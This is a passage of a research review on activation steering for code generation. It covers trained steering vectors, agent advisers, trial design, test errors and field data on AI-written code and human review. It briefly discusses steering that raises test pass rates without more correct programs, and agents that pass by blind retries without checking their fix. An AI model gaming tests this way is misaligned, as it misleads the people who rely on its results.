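| Steering that imitates a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Simple vectors like those used in most of the code experiments did very badly here. Jørgensen and Hansen got better results with SAE features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts and tuning the strength separately for each feature. Their scores were close to LoRA's, but prompting still scored higher. They suggest that this is to be expected of models trained to follow instructions, and they describe feature steering as "controlled" damage, which makes it less useful in production.

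Heyman and Vandeputte started from how prompting works. They ran a model with and without an instruction in the prompt and subtracted the activations token by token. The instruction changed the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. Their replacement is

x' = x + α · max(0, w · x + b) · v

where w, b and v come from training and the middle factor sets the strength for each token. Training minimises the gap between the steered activations and those that the prompt produces. Applied at every layer, this beat prompting on both models, though the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

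Results were mixed on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B scored 85.7% with a written instruction and 71.9% with the best steering alone. Combining steering with the written instruction worked better than either alone. One version of steering, applied at a single layer, raised accuracy in all four models tested, for instance from 72.5% to 89.8% in Phi-3-mini, but the text's coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points.

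It is unclear how much of this applies to correctness. Prompts work very well for requesting a topic or a format. Asking for correct code is different, because the model's default output is presumably already an attempt at correct code, and the request doesn't identify which operator is wrong. Prompting may therefore have less of an advantage on code than on AxBench. The imitation method is also limited, because it needs a prompt that works at least some of the time. On code, one could collect answers written under various careful-programmer prompts, keep only those that pass hidden tests, and train the vector to reproduce their activations. None of Heyman and Vandeputte's three benchmarks tests code.

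*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, steering almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can produce. This is essentially because prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they reach only a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shifted point has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them. But two slightly different activations can lead to the same program, so the proof doesn't show that steering can produce code that prompting can't, or that the code would be any better.

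### Vectors trained by reward

Steering vectors can also be trained instead of averaged from contrast pairs. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) put one vector at the end of each layer and trained only these vectors, using reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct solution to a mathematics problem.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same score as training all of its weights. On the harder MATH benchmark, it rose from 32.5% to 50.8%, against 52.4% for full training. Some other gains were larger, such as the base version of Llama's rise from 1% to 70% on GSM8K. However, an answer counted only if the model put it in a marked box, and a base model presumably fails mostly by not doing that.

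This is the most encouraging evidence about what a fixed vector can do. The trained vectors helped a lot even though they are fixed. Cho and colleagues suspected that using a fixed vector caused their losses on GSM8K. The models differ, but the problem may well be how people choose the vector, rather than that it is fixed.

Neither this paper nor its follow-up tested code. The method would transfer easily, with test results as the reward, but training would then take a lot of compute. In the follow-up, the model had to write 16 solutions to each of 128 problems for every training step. The vectors save memory but don't reduce the number of solutions needed.

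The follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), also examined what such vectors do. A vector trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the word was "Step", and with greedy decoding, adding it to the prompt gave higher accuracy than the last-layer vector.

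Vectors at earlier layers worked in less obvious ways, so an opening word doesn't explain every gain. But the result casts doubt on steering gains reported without testing whether starting the answer with the relevant text works as well. Tahimic and Cheng's feature most directly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks. Starting Gemma's answer with a comment mark might repair some of the same programs, and testing this would take an afternoon.

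Trained vectors also don't transfer reliably between models. Among related Qwen models, the best transfer kept 94% of the gain, but vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. A team that upgrades its model would have to retrain and recheck its vectors, whereas its prompts and tests would mostly still work.

### Correcting an agent with written advice

The word "steering" also covers methods that don't use the model's activations. One is LivePlan, which Liu and colleagues built for coding agents. It uses fixed rules to check the agent's steps for ten kinds of trouble, such as editing before finding the bug, repeating an action without progress, or submitting without checking the fix. When a rule is triggered, the agent receives short written advice, usually from a stronger model. For more serious problems, LivePlan also blocks the step. It works with closed models.

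The test used the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult tasks from real repositories. The last two columns count the tasks whose outcome changed.

| Agent's model | Solved without LivePlan | Solved with it | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 34.1% | 33 | 2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13.2% | 28.4% | 38 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 58.0% | 21 | 7 |

Gains of 5 to 15 points on repository work are far larger than any that activation steering has shown there. The adviser seems to break few tasks because it intervenes only when a rule triggers it. When it intervened every five steps instead, it repaired about as many tasks but broke 11 to 17.

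Luck inflates these figures somewhat. DeepSeek's percentages fit 57 tasks solved without LivePlan and 90 with it. On the 222 tasks where two plain runs agreed, the counts are 44 and 60. So about half of the extra solutions come from the roughly 40 tasks where the two plain runs differed. If the table uses one of those two runs, that run solved only 13 of these unstable tasks and the other solved about 27. Rerunning the model without advice would then have "repaired" about 27 tasks and "broken" 13. By comparison, LivePlan's number of repairs is unimpressive, but it broke only two tasks.

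On stable tasks alone, the gains were 3.4 to 9.9 points. That range may be too low because it excludes the near misses where advice could help most. Liu and colleagues recommend repeated paired runs to estimate how an intervention changes the chance of success.

Their comparison also leaves out two baselines. The first is running DeepSeek more times without the adviser, since its cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.15 and the extra $0.10 would have paid for two more runs. The second is having the stronger adviser do the tasks itself. A fair test of activation steering needs the same kinds of baseline.

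### A trial that could settle the question

Each experiment so far has left out some of the controls. Existing methods are enough to run a trial with all of them, but it would need more tasks and take longer.

It should use a strong current open model, since a vector that helps a small model could easily hurt a strong one.

The researchers would split the tasks before starting. One part serves to estimate the direction, another to choose the layer and strength, and the rest stays untouched until everything is fixed. The choice of strength should maximise pass@1, not the number of repairs. On the untouched tasks they would then compare:

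1. the plain model, run twice, to see how many outcomes change by themselves;
2. the model steered with the chosen direction;
3. the model steered with 20 random vectors of the same length at the same layer;
4. the best prompt found with the same amount of tuning, including prompts that just supply an opening token;
5. that prompt and the steering together;
6. a LoRA version trained on the same labelled programs.

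If the direction works no better than a random vector, it has a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of outperforming all 20 random vectors. If several of them outperform it, its effect probably comes only from disturbing the model's activations.

Each comparison should cover two conditions. In the first, the user has no tests and takes the first program. In the second, the user has a few tests, and every method gets the same fixed number of attempts, for example five. The second condition matters because steering could raise the chance that a single attempt works (pass@1) but make the attempts more alike, which could lower the chance that at least one of five works. In both conditions, the tests that grade the programs must stay hidden from the model. Some prompts should also contain no tests, to find out whether the steering vector merely increases the model's attention to tests in the prompt.

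Researchers should report correction and corruption rates separately, alongside the changes between the two plain runs. They should also check security, preferably with tests that attempt real attacks. Finally, they should freeze the vector and its settings and test them on languages and repositories that were not used to choose them. This may be the hardest test to pass, because correctness directions often transferred poorly even between types of Python task.

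### How many tasks it takes

Suppose that steering repairs 5% of all tasks and breaks 3%, for a net gain of 2 points. (These are shares of all tasks, unlike the correction and corruption rates.) As in the coin-toss calculation for Gemma, only the changed outcomes count. Let q be the share of them that are repairs, here 5/8 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 if steering did nothing on balance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of changed outcomes must be about

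m = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]² ≈ 123

Since 8% of tasks change, getting 123 changed outcomes takes 123 / 0.08 ≈ 1,540 tasks. HumanEval has 164, which would produce about 13 changed outcomes and a roughly 8% chance of a significant result.

| Repaired | Broken | Net gain (points) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 7 | 190 |
| 5% | 3% | 2 | 1,540 |
| 10% | 8% | 2 | 3,520 |
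| 5% | 4% | 1 | 7,040 |

The second and third rows have the same net gain, but the trial needs more than twice as many tasks when steering changes more outcomes. A few hundred tasks would be enough to replicate the Qwen result if the gains are as large as claimed. BigCodeBench, MBPP+ and HumanEval+ together have 1,682 tasks, barely enough to detect a 2-point gain once some are set aside for tuning.

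Generating several programs per task can make up for a shortage of tasks. Suppose that 16% of outcomes change between two plain runs, as they did for DeepSeek, and that the true effect of steering varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. Detecting a 2-point gain then takes about 3,300 tasks with one program per task and condition. With five programs it takes about 820 tasks, though the total number of programs rises by about a quarter. Extra programs don't reduce the variation between tasks, so beyond some point only new tasks help.

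### When the tests are wrong

All of this assumes that passing the hidden tests means being correct. Suppose that the tests accept a share u of the wrong programs and reject a share w of the right ones. If a share g of the programs is really correct, the measured pass rate is g(1 − w) + (1 − g)u. A true change Δ in correctness then appears as

Δ_measured = (1 − u − w)Δ

With both error rates at 10%, a real gain of 2 points would be measured as 1.6. This kind of error makes effects harder to detect but doesn't create them.

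It is worse if steering changes the tests' error rates. If half the programs are wrong and steering raises the share of wrong ones that pass the tests from 10% to 14%, pass@1 goes up by 2 points with no more correct programs. That gain is as large as the one the 1,540-task trial was designed to detect, and adding tasks would only make the false result more convincing. This could well happen when the direction comes from test labels, because wrong programs that pass the tests count as "correct" in the contrast pairs. Building the direction with one set of tests and grading with a much stronger one, like EvalPlus's, would reduce the risk.

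Tests that reject correct programs cause a different problem for strong models. If 10% of the tasks have tests that no correct program can pass, a model that correctly solves the other 90% already has the highest score possible with correct code, so steering can only lower it.

Another weakness of repository benchmarks is that models may have seen the solutions in training. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of their agents' plain successes came from memory, because the agents had barely looked at the code before fixing it. They also note that researchers are retiring SWE-bench Verified, long the standard set of repository tasks, as a main measure of progress.

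When judging a pass, it can help to look at how the agent reached its answer. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 successful runs on SWE-bench Verified by agents using eight models. They scored each run against other successful runs on the same task and classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent retried blindly, undid its own progress or never checked the fix. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model.

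A lucky pass doesn't mean the program is wrong, so the 10.7% is not an error rate for the tests. The cut-off is also partly a convention, and an unusual but sensible approach may score badly because few other runs resemble it. The measure would still be useful in a steering trial, because it could show whether a vector raised the pass rate mainly by adding lucky passes. In that case the agent would have become more persistent or luckier, but not more careful, and its gains might not hold on a repository where tests are slow and each retry is expensive.

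## What is at stake for software in use

Most programs written by steered models so far have been short answers to benchmark tasks, and nobody relies on these programs. The practical value of steering depends on how much AI-written code goes into real software, how often it fails there, and who can steer the models that write it.

### How much code AI writes

The highest figures for AI-written code come from technology companies describing their own work. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May, and its prospectus for a stock market listing puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at more than 90%. The Russian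 company Yandex claims that AI wrote 90% of its new lines of code in November (Sostav, *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*).

The companies produced all these figures, and Google and Anthropic both sell coding models. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also doesn't say how much of the code reaches production without human edits, and it acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

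Elsewhere the share seems to be lower, though still large. GitHub is the biggest site for storing and sharing code, and its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), covers the year to September 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes that others can check before merging them into a project. Agents drafted 17% of those on GitHub in March and over 40% in September, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. In a survey by the software company Sonar, which EconoTimes also describes, 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects, but its method misses any use that leaves no trace.

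These figures measure code at different stages. Programmers accept some of the code a model suggests, projects merge some of what they accept, and companies deploy some of what is merged. The 30% for GitHub Copilot, from Dohmke and colleagues in 2023, is the share of suggestions that programmers accepted when the model mostly completed a line or a function as they typed. Google's 75% refers to new code that engineers approved, and GitHub's 40% refers to pull requests that agents started, whether or not they were merged. Among merged pull requests, GitHub detected AI involvement in about 40% to 44% of those in TypeScript, Python and Rust, and in 21% to 34% of those in Java, C# and C++. None of these sources gives the share of deployed code, which matters most for reliability because a bad suggestion does no harm if the programmer deletes it.

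### Whether quality has suffered

The most detailed field study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. The study's more cautious estimate is a factor of 1.46. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and removes changes that affected everyone in the same month.

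Quality did not obviously collapse. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

Less reassuringly, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. Without issue-tracker data, He and colleagues couldn't tell which.

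Review changed much more than these measures of quality did. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The total number of pull requests also grew 3.1-fold, so the number with no human review must have grown about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11).

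A larger study, by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, found the opposite reaction from reviewers. It examined data from more than 700 software companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced coding agents, the volume of code rose by 30%. Reviewers asked for changes in nearly twice the share of pull requests and wrote 35% more comments on each, and the average time to merge rose by 49%. The rate at which companies completed planned tasks didn't change significantly. More requests for changes could mean that the code got worse or that reviewers became warier of it.

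The evidence from open-source projects is also mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests by a human working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than those from humans, even though they merged faster. *Comprehension Audits* found that AI pull requests were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. A few very active contributors may account for most of the gap.

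More code has also not led to much more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (recorded changes) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people still have to review and release the code, and that extra AI output is a poor substitute for their effort. If they are right, reducing the amount of checking that AI-generated code needs would be more valuable than generating it faster.

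These studies don't measure faults per change in released software. Counts of undone changes and follow-up fixes miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, linked AI adoption to both higher throughput and greater instability. This is a correlation, and it doesn't separate AI-written code from other code.

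### One bug on its way to production

Suppose that an online shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and the model writes this:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5
```

A customer whose order comes to exactly 50 euros pays 5 euros too much, because the comparison should be `>=`. The bug has to get through several steps to reach that customer:

1. A developer or agent gives the model the task, and the model writes the function.
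2. The agent pushes the change to the shared repository, which starts automated checks. As Kumari, in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, explains, these can include tests, checks that existing features still work, and scans for security vulnerabilities. The shop's tests use orders of 20 and 80 euros, so they pass, and the scan has nothing to find.
3. An AI reviewer, a human reviewer or both look at the pull request. The line looks normal, and only someone who compares it with the task description will see the mistake.
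4. The team merges the change and releases a new version.
5. Monitoring software watches for crashes, slow pages and unusual error rates. This function causes none of these, so the team first hears of the bug when a customer complains.

Steering can prevent the bug only at step 1, while the model is choosing between `>` and `>=`. For example, it could make the model attend more to the words "or more" in the task.

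An alarm based on activations could make the model try again at step 1, or show reviewers where to look between steps 2 and 3. It could also prompt an agent to write another test for the code around the suspicious line, and a test with an order of exactly 50 euros would expose this bug. Raising an alarm is easier than steering because it doesn't require identifying the right operator.

The alarm also doesn't need the activations of the model that wrote the code, since Ribeiro and Devanbu's directions could score programs written by other models. A team that writes code with a closed model could run a small open model on each pull request to score the code. It could score the code again after a human edits it, since the edits would make a score from the original generation out of date. The unsolved problem is how to make such scores accurate on new kinds of task.

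### A team with 1,000 changes a month

Suppose that a team receives 1,000 AI-written changes a month and that 100 of them contain a bug. Automated tests catch half of the bugs, and reviewers find 40% of the rest. The team fixes the bugs it finds and merges all the changes, so 30 bugs reach users. These rates are only for illustration.

Steering repairs 15 of the faulty changes and breaks 5 good ones, a net gain of one percentage point. A much larger gain is unlikely for a model that is right 90% of the time, because gains shrink as the pass rate rises. If the bugs that steering removes are typical, the number that reach users falls from 30 to 27. If the tests would have caught all the removed bugs anyway, such as a wrong function name, users see no improvement.

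If the alarm is as accurate as estimated earlier for a gate with an AUROC of 0.842, it catches 66% of failures and flags 15% of good programs. The tests find no problem in 950 of the changes, but 50 of these contain a bug. The alarm flags 33 of the faulty changes and 135 of the good ones, so four out of five flags are false. Spending an extra half hour on each flagged change takes reviewers 84 hours a month. If this raises the share of bugs they find in flagged changes from 40% to 70%, about 10 fewer bugs reach users. Spending the same time on 168 changes chosen at random would prevent fewer than three.

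| Scenario | Bugs after tests | Bugs that reach users |
|---|---|---|
| No steering or alarm | 50 | 30 |
| Steering removes 10 typical bugs | 45 | 27 |
| Steering removes 10 bugs that tests would catch | 50 | 30 |
| Steering removes 10 typical bugs, but reviewers find only 20% | 45 | 36 |
| Alarm, with extra review of flagged changes | 50 | 20 |
| Alarm, with no review of unflagged changes | 50 | 27 |

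In the last row, the team stops reviewing 782 changes a month and still ships slightly fewer bugs than before. This result depends on t, the share of surviving bugs that the alarm flags. Dropping all other review reduces shipped bugs only if 0.7t > 0.4, or t > 57%. The 66% comes from predicting failed tests, and bugs that have already passed a test are probably harder to detect. The probe behind that figure also read only the task prompt, so it would mostly flag difficult tasks, which good reviewers may already check more closely.

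### Who can steer, and at what cost

Anyone who runs an open model can read and change its activations. Users of a closed model normally get only text, sometimes with token probabilities, so only the provider can steer it. In GitHub Copilot, for example, developers can choose from dozens of models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but they can't add a steering vector to any of them. A provider could build steering into its service, but users would have no easy way to check how it affected the kind of code they work on.

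Switching to an open model to steer it makes sense only if that model is already nearly as good as the closed one, and the strongest models are currently closed. Suppose the closed model solves 90% of a team's tasks and the open one solves 80%. Even if steering fixed 18% of the open model's failures, the rate implied by the hardware-code results, and broke none of its correct solutions, the open model would solve only 83.6%. Steering makes more sense for teams that already use open models because of cost or privacy.

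Teams that use several models would also need a separate vector and separate tests for each one. In September 2026, 61% of the Copilot users who picked their own model used more than one, @IT reports.

The extra computation is a much smaller obstacle. Adding a vector at one layer takes a few thousand multiplications and additions per token, while a model with 2 billion parameters already does about 4 billion operations per token. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that fixed vectors added negligible delay to two Gemma-2 models running on a single graphics processor. Its own method, which computes a different change for each token, took 1.52 times as long per token on the smaller model and 1.39 times on the larger one. Preparation can also be quick, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports about 15 minutes for its own method, with no more memory than the model needs to run.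 For code, most of the effort goes into collecting labelled programs and measuring how many the vector breaks.

Serving software has begun to support steering. vLLM is a widely used open-source program that runs models for many users at once. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for it that changes the activations at chosen layers. Each request can have its own vector, strength and layers, so a team could steer only some kinds of task, or steer a random half of its requests and compare the results with the other half. The plug-in can also save activations, which an alarm needs.

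Large models don't fit on one graphics processor, so the software splits each layer's calculations across several, which makes the models harder to steer. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to steer models split like this, but notes that two common open-source steering libraries don't yet support it. The difficulty is partly one of engineering, and it may help explain why so few of the code experiments used large models.

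### If people review less

A team that hears its model has become more reliable may check the code less carefully. In the example, steering cuts the number of bugs by a tenth, but the benefit disappears if reviewers find 33% of the remaining bugs instead of 40%. If they find only 20%, the team ships 36 bugs a month instead of 30. A fall to 20% is plausible, because the share of pull requests with a human-written comment nearly halved at the company that He and colleagues studied, without any claim that steering had improved the code. That drop happened mostly because each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

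Reviewers could also find fewer bugs even if they are as careful as before, because untidy code often alerts them to a mistake. If steering mainly makes code tidier and more complete, the remaining bugs will be in code that looks sound, as in the delivery fee example. Reviewers who have learned to associate clean code with careful work would be more likely to approve it.

None of the field studies tested how people react to steered code, and the existing evidence on AI-written code is mixed. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI-written pull requests got about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Human review still declined there, mainly because the company chose to route more changes through automated review and approval. A claimed gain in reliability could easily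 encourage managers to automate more of the process.

The team would have trouble noticing a mistake from its own bug reports. If bugs reach users independently, at an average of 30 a month without steering and 27 with it, the monthly count varies by more than five from chance alone. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 50 months with steering and 50 without. A similar increase in bugs would be just as hard to detect. Before relaxing any checks, the team would therefore need a controlled trial with hidden tests to show that steering helps.

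He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may merge without human review. A team testing steering could keep those rules fixed during the trial. The right rules also depend on what the software does. In Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work*, Nadia Rinsky of JetBrains, which makes programming tools, suggests that developers can hand over more of the work on an early prototype, while a person may need to closely review every change to a critical service.
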